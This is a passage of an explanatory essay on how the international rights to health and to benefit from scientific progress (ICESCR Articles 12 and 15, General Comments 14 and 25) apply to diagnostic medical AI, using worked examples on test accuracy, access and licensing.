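# The right to health and the right to benefit from scientific progress as standards for assessing medical AI

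## What are the two rights, and whom do they bind?

The right to health and the right to science are two of the economic, social and cultural rights that states have recognised in international law since the Second World War. The right to health is a claim to the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health. The right to science is short for the right to take part in scientific progress and enjoy its benefits. Both are decades older than diagnostic AI, which is software that uses machine learning to detect, rule out or suggest a disease from images, tests, records or a patient's own description. Examples include a program that marks possible tumours on a mammogram and a chatbot that proposes causes for a rash.

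Lawyers and ethicists who apply human rights to medical AI usually ask what it endangers. The two rights also give them grounds to ask whether it provides people with something they have a claim to and did not have before. The answer depends on what states promised, how much of that they must deliver now, and what obligations a company has when it has signed no treaty.

### The texts

Both rights are in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. Under Article 25, everyone has a right to a standard of living "adequate for the health and well-being" of themselves and their family, including food, clothing, housing and medical care. Under Article 27, everyone has a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". A declaration is a statement of principle, and states take on no legal obligation by voting for one. *Medical artificial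 intelligence and the right to health* (Prince, Ong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UDHR is foundational but not legally binding.

A human rights treaty binds the states that ratify it. Each state must bring its national law into line with the treaty and is accountable to the other parties, to the international community and to the people living in its territory, according to the United Nations' *Fact Sheet No.16 (Rev.1), The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*. The United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), known as the ICESCR or the Covenant, turned these two rights into law. It has been in force since 3 January 1976.

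The parties to the Covenant recognise everyone's right to "the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health" in Article 12(1). Article 12(2) lists steps they must take, including preventing, treating and controlling diseases and creating conditions that assure medical attention to everyone in the event of sickness. It does not use the word "diagnosis", but treating or controlling a disease requires identifying it first. The parties also recognise everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications" in Article 15(1)(b), and commit themselves in Article 15(2) to the "diffusion" of science as well as its development. Diffusion is the more relevant commitment for a diagnostic tool that works well in a few university hospitals but is unavailable elsewhere.

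These provisions are short, and "highest attainable" is open to many readings. Much of the detail comes from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (CESCR, or the Committee), the expert body that monitors the Covenant and publishes its interpretations as general comments. *General Comment No. 14* (2000), on health, sets out four standards for health services: availability, accessibility, acceptability and quality. *General comment No. 25* (2020), on science, includes medical applications among the scientific applications that people have a right to enjoy.

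Sources differ slightly on how much weight such documents carry. The Center for Economic and Social Rights (CESR), an advocacy group, calls them official guidance on the scope of states' obligations. Prince and colleagues are more cautious, describing them as not legally binding but of considerable weight. A state does not break the treaty merely by reading Article 12 differently from the Committee, but it should expect to defend its reading when the Committee next reviews its record.

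Special Rapporteurs are less closely tied to the treaty than the Committee is. They are independent experts whom the UN Human Rights Council, a body of member states, appoints to report on a single theme or country. Their reports are not binding, but they contribute to documents with more authority. For example, the Committee listed a Special Rapporteur's report on the benefits of scientific progress among the important texts that preceded General Comment 25. The Committee has only begun to consider AI. At its February 2026 session it held what its chair called "an initial reflection" on AI and Covenant rights, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Closing of session* (2026). So far, therefore, it is mostly scholars who have applied the two rights to diagnostic software.

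### How much a state owes, and when

The drafters of the Covenant knew that no government could give everyone excellent medical care at once, so Article 2(1) requires each party to take steps, "to the maximum of its available resources", towards "achieving progressively the full realization" of the rights. Lawyers call this progressive realization. A country with a dozen radiologists and no breast-screening programme does not breach the Covenant merely because most women there cannot get a mammogram this year, but it does if it takes no steps to change that. The Committee wants the first steps taken immediately or within a reasonably short time. In General Comment 25 it asks that they be "deliberate, concrete and targeted", such as a training scheme with a budget rather than just a statement of strategy.

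A state's duty grows with its means. A wealthy state that could easily pay for regular eye screening for everyone with diabetes, but does not, is more at fault than a poor state that cannot. The duty extends beyond what a poor state can pay for itself, because the parties promised to act through international assistance and co-operation as well as on their own. But Prince and colleagues stress that the right to health is not a right to be healthy, and they accept that some treatments cost so much, and help so few people, that it would be unfair to expect a state to supply them.

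A duty this flexible would be easy to evade, since a government can always say that it is moving as fast as it can afford to. The Committee therefore gives some minimum level of each right priority over everything else. It developed these core obligations in *General comment No. 3* (1990), reasoning that without such a minimum the Covenant would lose most of its purpose. In the passage that Right to Education quotes from that comment, a state may still plead lack of money, but it must show that it made every effort to use all its resources to meet the minimum first. A government that had just bought a proton-therapy centre for the capital while whole rural districts had no primary care would struggle to show this.

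Prince and colleagues read the later comment on health more strictly. They hold that a state must meet two core obligations whatever its finances: freedom from discrimination in healthcare, and a national plan for meeting the right. The two readings differ less than they seem to, at least on the plan, because few states could seriously claim to be too poor to write one. Prince and colleagues also suggest that the minimum core rises as better care becomes feasible and cost-effective, which is more doubtful. The "highest attainable standard" does rise with technology, but the minimum core was meant to be what even the poorest states can meet, and if it rose with every new device, they would soon be unable to meet it.

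The Committee also applies a strong presumption against backward steps, which it calls retrogressive measures. A ministry that shuts down a working tuberculosis-screening programme to save money has to show that the cut was necessary and proportionate. Under General Comment 25, it must also end the cut once the need has passed, keep meeting its core obligations and ensure that disadvantaged groups do not bear a disproportionate share of the loss. By the same logic, a ministry would have to justify replacing the programme's clinicians with software that found fewer cases.

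States may realize both rights progressively, but the ban on discrimination in Article 2(2) applies immediately, and any limits a state places on either right must meet the conditions of Article 4.

A state's duties can also be sorted by the kind of conduct they require. The usual terms, which the Committee applied to health in General Comment 14, are respect, protect and fulfil. To respect the right to health, a state must not interfere with it, for example by barring undocumented migrants from public cancer screening. To protect it, the state must stop others from interfering, as a regulator does when it takes a skin-cancer app off the market because the app misses melanomas. To fulfil it, the state must provide or enable care, for example by paying for software that reads chest X-rays in district clinics without a radiologist. The duties to protect and fulfil can conflict. A regulator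 that holds a tool back for another year of testing protects patients in case the tool is bad, but also deprives them of a year of earlier diagnoses if it turns out to be good.

### States, signatories and companies

The Covenant binds states, and only those that have joined it. It had 173 parties in July 2026, according to the table of parties in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. This is consistent with the figure of 172 in September 2024 given by the Committee's then chair (Craciunean-Tatu, 2025, *Introduction of the report of the Committee*), since Saint Kitts and Nevis acceded that November. Joining does not guarantee much engagement. At the meeting that closed the Committee's session in February 2026, the chair said that 21 parties had yet to submit even a first report on how they carry out the Covenant, and that 15 of those reports were more than ten years late.

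Among the states not party to the Covenant, the United States matters most for medical AI. It signed the Covenant on 5 October 1977 but has never ratified it. The Verdragenbank table lists Andorra, Comoros, Cuba and Palau in the same position. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose, but it does not owe the duties in Articles 12 and 15. Of the two Covenants, the United States is bound only by the one on civil and political rights (United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law, 2021).

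This gap matters because many of the leading AI developers are American, but it is smaller than it first appears because a patient's protection usually depends on the state where she is treated. Kenya and Germany are both parties, and each owes its duties to the patients in its hospitals wherever the software was written.

Companies cannot join the Covenant, and it places no direct obligations on them. Their responsibility to respect human rights is set out in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011 and which are not a treaty. Under these principles, a company should avoid infringing people's rights and should address the harms it is involved in. To do this, it should carry out due diligence, which means continually checking how its products and operations affect people. *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights* (Raso, Hilligoss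 and colleagues, 2018) describes the principles as especially relevant to AI because businesses lead its development and use. States still have their own duty to supervise companies. In 2017 the Committee adopted General Comment 24 on business activities, which includes duties that extend beyond a state's own territory, according to a Committee statement on the website of the advocacy group GI-ESCR.

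A developer falls short of its responsibility to respect rights if its software misreads scans of dark skin or leaks patient records, but not if it never builds a tuberculosis tool for countries that cannot pay for one. A company may choose to do such work, and that would be welcome, but any duty to bring the tool to those patients falls on their own state, with help from others.

### What a diagnostic tool gets right and wrong

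The first generation of diagnostic software, as Raso and colleagues describe it, applied rules that people had coded by hand and could not improve from the cases it processed. Machine-learning systems instead derive patterns from large numbers of examples, such as scans with a known diagnosis. Evaluators cannot check such a system by reading its rules, so they test it on patients whose true condition they know and count the errors.

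A test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it correctly flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. Suppose a clinic uses a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity to screen 1,000 people, 20 of whom have the disease. The tool flags 18 of the 20 ill people and misses 2. It clears 931 of the 980 healthy people and wrongly flags 49. Of the 67 people flagged, only 18, roughly one in four, are ill.

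In a specialist ward where 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the same tool, with the same two percentages, flags 180 ill patients and 40 healthy ones, so more than four in five alarms are right. A good result in a specialist hospital is therefore weak evidence of how well a tool would serve a village screening programme, where most people are well and a false alarm may mean a needless day's travel to a hospital.

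The two numbers also trade off against each other. Most of these tools produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the tool raises an alarm. A lower cut-off catches more disease but frightens more healthy people. Choosing the cut-off requires both a medical judgement and a judgement about whose interests count for how much, which makes it partly a question about rights.

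### Harms and contributions

Prince and colleagues observe that discussions of AI and human rights generally focus on how rights can help to regulate AI, with privacy as the standard example. They do so with good reason, since a lawyer can identify a breach of privacy or an act of discrimination and a court can forbid it, whereas a failure to realise the right to health quickly enough is much harder to establish. The Guiding Principles reinforce this focus, because the due diligence they set out for companies is a search for adverse impacts.

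The evidence also seemed to justify it. In 2018, Raso and colleagues surveyed six uses of AI and concluded that AI affected privacy most, followed by equality, free expression, association, assembly and work, and that the effect on these rights had been more negative than positive. Their survey is now eight years old, and its list of affected rights did not include health.

The same study contains the better method, which is to assess the difference the software makes, whether good or bad. Raso and colleagues argue that courts, banks and hospitals were already helping and harming people's rights before they adopted AI. Imagine a tool that misses one tuberculosis case in ten. It is a danger to patients compared with perfect detection, a large improvement in a district where the existing service misses three in ten, and a step back in a hospital that misses one in twenty. An assessor who leaves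 out this baseline of existing care may blame the software for failures, or credit it with successes, that were there before it.

Looking for contributions means asking whether people enjoy a right more fully with the tool than they did without it. This is a stricter test than avoiding harm, because software that violates nobody's privacy and treats every group alike still contributes nothing if it goes unused. Prince and colleagues give the example of vaccines, which began as an invention and became a standard means of fulfilling the right to health, so that a state is now expected to justify failing to offer the common ones. An approach that records only harms would miss such a change, as well as what patients lose when a hospital turns down a tool that would have found their cancers earlier.

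Raso and colleagues found that one system can improve the enjoyment of a right for some people and worsen it for others. The benefit to some patients does not cancel the harm to those for whom detection got worse, even if the average detection rate rose.

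## What does the right to health ask of a diagnostic tool?

An assessor needs to know what the right to health contains before judging whether patients enjoy it more fully with a tool than without it. The fullest account is General Comment 14, which the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights adopted in May 2000. Its examples are mostly hospitals, drugs and vaccines, so applying it to software takes some interpretation.

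### A right to services and conditions

The Committee reads the right to health as a claim to the facilities, goods, services and conditions people need for the best health they can attain, given their biology, their circumstances and their state's resources. It is not a right to be healthy, which no state could honour, because genes, individual susceptibility and risky habits all affect health and no government fully controls any of them. An assessor should therefore look at the service more than at any one patient's outcome. If a good screening programme misses a woman's tumour, the state has not necessarily failed her, and a woman whose district has no screening may have the stronger complaint even if she never develops cancer.

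The right also includes freedoms, such as freedom from medical treatment and experimentation without consent. A hospital that tests an unproven tool on patients without telling them could infringe this freedom even if the tool proves accurate.

The right to health covers more than medical care. The drafters of Article 12 declined to adopt the World Health Organization's definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, but the Committee nevertheless reads the article as extending to the "underlying determinants of health", such as safe water, sanitation, food, housing, working conditions and health education. Tuberculosis, for example, spreads in crowded, badly ventilated homes, and undernourished people develop it more often. Software that detects the disease does not improve their housing or diet. A government that paid for such software out of its water budget could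 leave people worse off overall.

The Committee also warns that spending should not disproportionately favour expensive curative services for a privileged few over primary and preventive care for many more people. Funding an AI system to plan cancer surgery at one private hospital could conflict with this guidance, but funding a cheap screening tool for village clinics probably would not.

### Availability and accessibility

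A hypothetical phone app that screens for tuberculosis can illustrate the Committee's four standards for health services. The user records a few coughs and answers ten questions about her symptoms, and the app then shows whether she should have a laboratory test. The app is free and runs on a cheap smartphone, but it works only in English, in a country where a third of the people do not speak it.

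Tlaleng Mofokeng, a physician who was the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to health from August 2020 to July 2026, applied the same standards to digital health as a whole, from telemedicine to AI. *Digital innovation, technologies and the right to health* (Mofokeng, 2023) gives a good idea of where an app like this would do well or badly.

Availability means that a country has enough functioning facilities, goods, services and programmes, including trained staff. The measure for the app is how many more people complete a tuberculosis test each month than before, not how many download it. An assessor would want counts of completed tests by district from before and after the launch, and records of how often the app failed for lack of power, signal or a software update. She would also ask whether the laboratories can handle the extra patients. Mofokeng found that remote care can relieve staff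 shortages in poorer countries that lose health workers to emigration, and can help people stuck on waiting lists. But much of it needs a connection, and an estimated 2.9 billion people were still offline in 2021, 96% of them in developing countries. An app that worked without a signal would avoid part of this problem.

General Comment 14 divides accessibility into four dimensions. One is physical accessibility, which means that services are within safe reach of everyone, including people in rural areas and people with disabilities. The app lets people screen themselves at home, but it saves little travel if the laboratory is two days away, so the figure to collect is how long it takes a patient to get from home to a completed diagnosis. Trials with blind and deaf users would show whether they can operate the app. Mofokeng cautions that digital tools should not lead governments to withdraw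 money from physical facilities. If the ministry closed a rural clinic because everyone now had the app, people who needed an examination would have to travel further.

Economic accessibility means that everyone can afford the service and that poorer households do not bear a disproportionate share of the cost. The app is free, but patients need a phone and mobile data, and they may pay bus fare to the laboratory and lose a day's wages. A household survey could measure these costs as a share of income, separately for rich and poor families. Mofokeng notes that remote care is often cheaper for patients because they save on travel and unpaid leave. She also cites a 2020 estimate that 300 million fewer women than men used the internet on a mobile phone, so savings that depend on owning a phone will go to men more often than to women.

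Information accessibility is the right to seek, receive and share information about health without giving up the confidentiality of one's own data. Evaluators can check whether the user understands that a reassuring result does not rule out tuberculosis by asking her to explain the result in her own words. They also need to trace where the recording and the result go after they leave the phone. Anonymity can be an advantage of digital tools, and Mofokeng describes young people who used them to get information about HIV and sexual health. But she also received a report that some people stopped seeking HIV treatment after the authorities linked it to a biometric identity system.

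The English-only app is weakest on the remaining requirement, non-discrimination. Services must be accessible to all, in law and in fact, and especially to the most vulnerable. The Committee lists language among the prohibited grounds of discrimination, and its definition covers effects as well as intentions, so the app could still be discriminatory even though the developer never meant to exclude anyone. Whether the exclusion is unlawful would depend on the state's justification for it.

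The Committee wants states to break down their health indicators by the prohibited grounds of discrimination, and the same breakdown would show who uses the app and who gets a diagnosis through it. The assessor should also look at how the app affects people who never use it. Their queue at the clinic may get shorter if English speakers screen themselves at home, but if the ministry moves nurses out of the clinic because the app exists, people who speak other languages lose a service.

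A ministry might want to launch a tool in English and add other languages later. Progressive realization leaves some room for a staged rollout, but the ban on discrimination applies immediately. The ministry would have a much stronger case if it kept nurse-led screening open in the meantime and set a budget and a date for each translation.

Real obstacles can be worse than this imaginary one. Sara Davis, a professor of digital health and rights at the University of Warwick, interviewed a group of female sex workers in Ghana. Davis (2023) recounts in *Human Rights in Digital Health* that they shared a smartphone with a friend because they could not each afford one, and constantly feared losing it in a police raid. They could not use the online sexual-health information because it was in English and they knew only Ga, a local language. Translation would have removed the language barrier, but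 not the cost of a phone or the threat of police raids. An assessor who checked language, price and safety separately, each against the general population, could easily miss how little of the service reached these women.

### Acceptability and quality

Under General Comment 14, an acceptable service respects medical ethics and people's culture, takes account of gender and age, protects confidentiality and improves the health of those it serves. Usage figures alone are weak evidence of acceptability, because patients may use a tool they dislike when they have no alternative. Interviews with people who refused the app or gave up halfway would be more informative. Some may fear that their family will overhear the recording, or that a friend who shares the phone will see the result.

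Mofokeng treats language mainly as a matter of acceptability. One of her examples, also from Ghana, is a free telephone hotline on sexual and reproductive health that an NGO ran in nine national languages after consulting local young adults about its design. The hotline shows that a service in many languages is feasible. But a hotline needs staff who speak the language, whereas a developer who translates a diagnostic app's symptom questionnaire has to retest the app's accuracy, because the answers affect the result and "breathless" or "fever" may not have an exact equivalent.

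Quality is the standard closest to what engineers and doctors already measure. Services must be scientifically and medically appropriate, which the Committee takes to include skilled staff and scientifically approved drugs and equipment. States must also control how private firms market medical equipment, so it matters whether a regulator has examined the app's claims. The best evidence would be a study that measures the app's sensitivity and specificity among the people who will use it, on the phones they own, and compares its results with those of the screening they get now. Somebody has to repeat this check when the software changes.

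On AI and quality, Mofokeng reports that rural networks supported by Britain's National Health Service have used AI to recognise early signs of cancer. She cites a submission by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, but gives no figures for how many cancers the software found or missed. But she also notes the World Health Organization's concern that AI may lead to care from unregulated providers. She adds her own concern that training data that leave out people marginalised by race, class, disability or migration status can make those people invisible to the resulting tools.

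The Committee calls the four standards interrelated and essential, so an assessor should not average them. An app that detected 99% of cases among English speakers would still fail on accessibility. But the Committee lets the precise application of the standards vary with conditions in each country, so a tool that would be a poor substitute for a chest clinic in Berlin may be a reasonable first step where the nearest X-ray machine is a day's journey away.

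### The core obligations

General Comment 14 lists six core obligations and five more "of comparable priority". A diagnostic tool could help a great deal with some of them and hardly at all with others.

| Obligation | What a diagnostic tool could contribute |
|---|---|
| **Core obligations** | |
| Access to health services without discrimination, especially for vulnerable or marginalised groups | A great deal, if it works for those groups and they can use it |
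| Essential food that is safe and nutritious | Very little: it might identify malnourished children but cannot feed them |
| Basic shelter, housing, sanitation and safe water | Nothing directly |
| Essential drugs | Some help in showing who needs which drug and how much to order |
| Equitable distribution of health facilities, goods and services | A great deal if underserved districts get it first; it widens the gap if they get it last |
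| A national health strategy and plan based on epidemiological evidence | Useful data on where disease occurs and among whom |
| **Obligations of comparable priority** | |
| Reproductive, maternal and child health care | A great deal, for example by finding dangerous pregnancies earlier |
| Immunization against major infectious diseases | A little, by revealing outbreaks where few people have had the vaccine |
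| Prevention, treatment and control of epidemic and endemic diseases | A great deal, by finding cases sooner |
| Education and information about the main health problems | Some, if it explains results in a language the patient understands |
| Training for health workers, including in human rights | A little, if staff can learn from cases they missed |

The division between the two groups has legal consequences. According to the Committee, a state cannot justify failing to meet the six core obligations "under any circumstances whatsoever". Prince and colleagues apply a rule this strict to only two of the six. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the sentence just before it, which still lets a state plead a lack of resources, and a bankrupt government could not house everyone however strictly the rule was worded.

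Disease control, the most obvious use of a diagnostic tool, is in the second group, so the absolute rule does not cover it. Non-discriminatory access and equitable distribution are in the first group. A ministry that wants to present a tool as part of its core obligations therefore has a better case if the tool brings diagnosis to people who had none than if it finds a few more cancers in a hospital that already has specialists. Even then, the ministry could meet the obligation by other means, such as nurses with microscopes. Whether a state could ever owe people the software itself depends on what has become attainable.

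### Diagnosis without treatment

A diagnosis does little for the right to health unless someone acts on it. Several passages of General Comment 14 support this view. Acceptable services must "improve the health status of those concerned". The Committee includes screening programmes alongside treatment and essential drugs in its account of medical attention for the sick. On maternal and reproductive health, it asks for access to information and to the resources people need to act on it.

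People can go untreated even after a correct result. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 people in a district have tuberculosis, that all of them use the app, and that it correctly flags 90. Half of the 90 reach a laboratory, which has supplies to test two-thirds of those who arrive. That gives 30 confirmed cases. If the pharmacy has drugs for two-thirds of them, 20 people start treatment. Raising the app's sensitivity to 95% would add about one patient, assuming the same proportions dropped out at each later step, whereas a reliable drug supply would add ten. An assessor who looked only at the app's sensitivity would report 90% success, even though 80 of the 100 people with tuberculosis went untreated.

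Breast cancer survival is a real but less tidy example. The July bulletin in Health and Human Rights Journal's *Health and Human Rights News* (2026) reports World Health Organization estimates for women diagnosed between 2017 and 2021. Median five-year survival was 41.9% in low-income countries and 87.3% in high-income countries. All of these women had a diagnosis, so unequal treatment probably explains much of the gap. Late detection may explain some of it too, in which case earlier diagnosis could save lives if surgery and drugs were available. The figures cannot separate the two causes. Earlier detection also lengthens measured survival even when it does not postpone death, because the count of years starts sooner.

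A diagnosis can be useful even without a cure. A person with infectious tuberculosis can take steps to protect her family, and a dying patient can ask for pain relief instead of another round of useless treatment. Records of untreated cases also make it harder for a ministry to deny that it needs to buy more drugs. But a diagnosis can cost patients money and expose them to stigma, and for most treatable diseases patients need treatment as well as a diagnosis. A ministry that buys a screening tool should therefore budget for laboratory tests and drugs at the same time.

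### Benefits, present harms and the UN's position

After going through all four standards, Mofokeng concluded that people's experiences with digital tools were "not all good and not all bad". This is hard to dispute but too general to help a health minister choose between two products. Her point about money is more useful. Digital tools can make a health budget go further, but they can also be expensive, draw funds away from other priorities and coincide with deep cuts in welfare spending. She wanted governments to develop regulation before they adopt or expand digital tools, and to involve the people who will use the tools or be subject to them in developing it.

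Her evidence is a limited guide to diagnostic AI. She drew on the research literature and on submissions from governments and organisations, many of which described what digital technology can do rather than how often it does it. She gives AI diagnosis only a few sentences. Clinical trials are a better source on whether it works.

Davis welcomed the report, disclosing that she had supervised a consultant whose research contributed to it, but her own criticism was sharper. She was writing in June 2023, when journalists and world leaders were debating whether AI might threaten human existence, and she feared that the debate was drawing attention away from harms that digital health was already causing. Her main example is contact-tracing apps, which many governments rushed out early in the COVID-19 pandemic, often without adequate oversight. Many of the apps had few users, and tracing by health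 workers may have been more effective. She doubts that anyone will ever know how much public money they cost. She also describes software for setting priorities in HIV programmes, which relied on official data that omitted stigmatised groups, and health apps that may go on sharing data after users have opted out.

Contact-tracing apps do not diagnose anyone, and the evidence against them is less clear than Davis's account suggests. Mofokeng cites some studies that found the apps useful in slowing outbreaks and others that found no evidence that they worked. The apps are still relevant to diagnostic AI because governments launched them on the basis of mathematical models and looked for evidence of benefit afterwards. A ministry could easily do the same with a tool that reads X-rays.

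Davis's point about attention is weaker, since a government can regulate current products while preparing for future ones. Undiagnosed disease is also a present harm, so if present harms deserve priority, that is as much a reason to hurry with good tools as to stop bad ones. Davis accepts that AI could transform tasks such as diagnosing malignant tumours. The problem for the women she met in Ghana was largely that a benefit never reached them, even though agencies had spent millions of dollars on digital health for HIV there.

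She blames this partly on who makes the decisions. Governments have mostly written their digital health strategies with UN agencies, donors and companies, and without the communities concerned, although the Committee regards public participation in health decisions as part of the right. She observes that a Silicon Valley company is unlikely to pay for sexual-health information in Ga. This is a good argument for public funding and for consulting people like these women before the money is spent. She had raised similar concerns during the pandemic in *The Trojan Horse* (Davis, 2020), which described a rapid move to digital tools and AI, including for diagnosis, that private companies and UN agencies actively encouraged.

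Later publications support her to differing degrees. STOPAIDS's *Digital Rights at Risk* (2025) refers to studies showing that the rights to health and privacy are already at risk in digital spaces. The Leaflet's *Artificial Intelligence and the Right to Health* offers stronger support because it lists harms that have already happened, including discriminatory treatment of minorities and unreliable clinical tools.

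Mofokeng (2026) returned to the subject briefly in her last report to the Human Rights Council, *Health as an enabler of dignity*. She called for digital health systems that outsiders can audit, safeguards against bias, and clear ways to challenge an automated decision. Her successor, the Brazilian physician Mariângela Simão, began a three-year term on 1 August 2026. No statement by her on AI had been found by early December 2026. The mandate's 2026 report to the General Assembly is on health as a right that people can enforce in court. That topic was already set in May, when The Advocates for Human Rights listed it on its *Call for inputs* page. The 2023 report remains the mandate's main statement on digital health.

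## What does the right to benefit from scientific progress add?

The right to health already covers much of what a patient needs from a diagnostic tool, such as accuracy, an affordable price and a clinic within reach. The right to science overlaps with it on those points but goes further on the knowledge behind the tool: who has a say in what researchers work on, who can check the results, and how far a company may keep those results to itself.

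### A neglected right

While drafting Article 27 of the UDHR, the delegates removed the word "benefits". This left everyone with a right to "share in scientific advancement", which lawyers could have read as protecting only scientists. In *The Complex Interplay Between Intellectual Property and the Right to Science*, Yu (2025) recounts how the Cuban delegate, Guy Pérez Cisneros, persuaded them to restore the word by pointing out that "not everyone was sufficiently gifted to play a part in scientific advancement". The delegates also rejected a Soviet proposal that science must serve progress, democracy and peace, fearing that governments would use those aims as an excuse to control research.

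For the next sixty years hardly anyone used the right. Knoppers and Beauvais (2024), in *Implementing the human right to science in the context of health*, repeat its common nickname, "sleeping beauty". The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights observed that science was among the subjects that states paid least attention to in their reports. Zakout (2025), in *Can the right to science redress inequitable access to innovative cancer therapy?*, argues that the right was neglected partly because nobody had spelled out which duties followed from it.

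The revival began with expert meetings that UNESCO helped organise, which led to the Venice Statement of July 2009, a first account of what the right contains. According to the Global Campus of Human Rights, the organisers openly hoped to prompt a general comment. Farida Shaheed, the first UN Special Rapporteur on cultural rights, published a report on the right in 2012, and the Committee issued General Comment 25 in April 2020. Alexandra Xanthaki, who took over the cultural rights post in 2021, devoted a 2024 report to participation in science. Yu notes that she included a right not to participate, so that people can refuse to share their data or undergo a new treatment.

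### What General Comment 25 contains

In General Comment 25, the Committee defines applications as science used to address people's particular concerns and needs. Benefits are broader and include material products such as vaccines and instruments, the knowledge that research produces, and science's role in forming citizens who can think critically and join in public debate. A diagnostic model is therefore a benefit, and so are the studies behind it and the figures on how often it is wrong.

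The Committee also holds that everyone has a right to take part in science, although Article 15(1)(b) of the Covenant mentions only enjoying its benefits. The Committee notes that the English text of Article 27 of the UDHR has the verb "share", but the equally official French, Spanish and Russian texts have verbs meaning "participate". The drafters of the Covenant meant Article 15 to develop Article 27, so the Committee reads participation into Article 15 too.

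This argument alone is not conclusive, because the drafters of the Covenant chose different words and the UDHR is not binding. But Yu reports that the new wording passed with little dissent, which would be odd if delegates had thought they were removing half the right. The Committee also relies on Article 15(1)(a), which gives everyone a right to take part in cultural life, reasoning that science is part of culture.

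The right to benefit from scientific progress has five elements, four of which share their names with the standards for health services but differ in content. Availability means that science is progressing and its results are spreading, which requires laboratories, funding and open publication. Accessibility covers equal access to applications, to information about their risks and benefits, and to the chance to do science. Quality refers to the most advanced science that is generally accepted and verifiable, and includes regulation and certification. Acceptability means explaining and adapting science to suit different cultures without damaging its integrity, and following research ethics standards such as informed consent and confidentiality. The fifth element, freedom of research, has no counterpart in the right to health. It protects scientists from undue influence on their judgement and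 lets them question the ethics of a project or withdraw from it.

One of the twelve core obligations is to ensure access to applications of science that are "critical to the enjoyment of the right to health". The Committee does not define "critical", but the word arguably covers a tool that gives rural patients their only chance of having an eye disease diagnosed before they go blind, and not one that saves a radiologist ten minutes a day.

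The other passage, in paragraph 70, is broader. States must make available to everyone, without discrimination, "all the best available applications of scientific progress" that are necessary for the highest attainable standard of health. The Committee makes this duty subject to the state's resources and its obligations under other rights. It then adds that health plans should favour safe generic medicines over brand names, so "best" does not mean newest or most expensive. Whether either passage could oblige a state to pay for AI is a separate question. Molnár-Gábor (2024), in *Implementing the human right to science in the context of health-related data*, suggests more modestly that building systems for sharing health data could be one way for states to begin, since they must take their first steps within a reasonably short time.

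The Committee discusses AI in five paragraphs on emerging technologies, along with robotics, 3D printing and genetic engineering. It says AI could raise productivity enormously, but its medical example is biotechnology. It asks states to cooperate in regulating these technologies, because separate national rules would leave gaps. It also asks them to make decisions about the technologies within a human rights framework, which means that AI systems should avoid discrimination, people should be able to get an explanation of a system's decisions, and somebody should be accountable for its use. Finally, it asks states to address particular effects, such as job losses and the power that some companies gain from holding huge amounts of data.

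The second request includes a law requiring companies, especially large technology companies, to carry out human rights due diligence. This would partly fill the gap left by the Covenant, which places no direct obligations on companies. The request for explanations is harder to apply because a doctor, a patient and a regulator need different kinds of explanation, and the Committee does not specify which of them should get one or how detailed it should be. The Committee also promised to monitor the new technologies constantly, but its "initial reflection" on AI came only in 2026.

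### A model trained on patients' scans

Suppose the public health service of a middle-income country gives a foreign company 400,000 photographs of patients' retinas, along with the doctors' diagnoses. The company uses them to train a model that detects eye damage from diabetes, then licenses the model to the health service for a fee per patient. The licence keeps the model's workings secret and forbids hospitals from publishing their own tests of it.

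The right to science gives the patients a clearer claim to share in advances as they happen than the right to health does. They could ask the ministry why it accepted a version several years old if hospitals abroad were already using one that had proved better. They could not demand every update, because the newest version usually has the least evidence behind it. New treatments are not always shown to be better than existing ones. Zakout cites a Dutch study that found that 41% of the cancer drugs approved by the European Medicines Agency between 1995 and 2020 had an added benefit that was negative or could not be quantified.

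The right to health already includes participation in health decisions, but those decisions usually concern services. Under the right to science, people may also take part earlier, in deciding the direction of research. The patients in the photographs could have argued for a model that also detects glaucoma, or for one that works with the cheap cameras in village clinics. The Committee says only that "some decisions" about the orientation of research should be open to public scrutiny, with due respect for scientific freedom. This does not give patients a veto over a company's plans.

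The claim to open data is stronger, at least for the photographs. The Committee wants research data that states have funded to be accessible to the public, and here public hospitals took the photographs and paid the doctors who labelled them. An exclusive deal with one company would be hard to reconcile with public access. This claim does not extend to the model, because the company paid to train it and the Committee's sentence covers only publicly funded research.

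But open data can conflict with the patients' wishes. Knoppers and Beauvais describe Edward Dove's proposal to use the right to science as a ground for disclosing confidential records to researchers without individual consent when there is an overriding public interest. Xanthaki's right to refuse counts against such disclosure. A health service could reduce the conflict by removing names, letting only approved researchers use the photographs and allowing patients to opt out. Some conflict would remain, because each patient who opts out makes the collection slightly smaller and possibly less representative.

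Verification matters even more in this example. The Committee counts knowledge as science only if others can test it and possibly prove it false. A secret model can still meet this standard, because a hospital can measure its sensitivity and specificity without seeing the code. The ban on publishing such tests is a more serious obstacle than the secrecy, and it has nothing to do with how machine learning works. *Implementing the human right to science in the regulatory governance* (Ho, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Joshua Kroll making a similar point, that opacity comes from the balance of power between the parties, whatever technical tools they use.

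The right to health already includes international cooperation, but Article 15(4) adds a specific commitment to scientific contacts across borders. In General Comment 25, the Committee asks richer states to help poorer ones build their own research capacity and to make sure that developing countries can afford the results of research. It also asks a company's home state to make sure that the company respects the right abroad. Besides a discount, the country that supplied the photographs could therefore ask for training for its own engineers or a copy of the model that they could adapt, either of which would help it make the next tool itself.

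### Patents, secrets and prices

The licence fee determines how many people the model reaches. If the company charges $8 a patient and the ministry has $40,000 for a district where 20,000 people have diabetes, the ministry can screen 5,000 of them. At $2 it could screen them all. Analysing one more photograph costs the company very little, but the company might never have built the model without the prospect of the higher fee.

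In General Comment 25, the Committee credits intellectual property with encouraging private investment in research but identifies three problems. Private money goes to profitable projects, so diseases of the poor get too little research. Some rules restrict the sharing of scientific information, for example by giving a company exclusive control over its data for a period. And patent holders can set prices that poor people and poor countries cannot pay.

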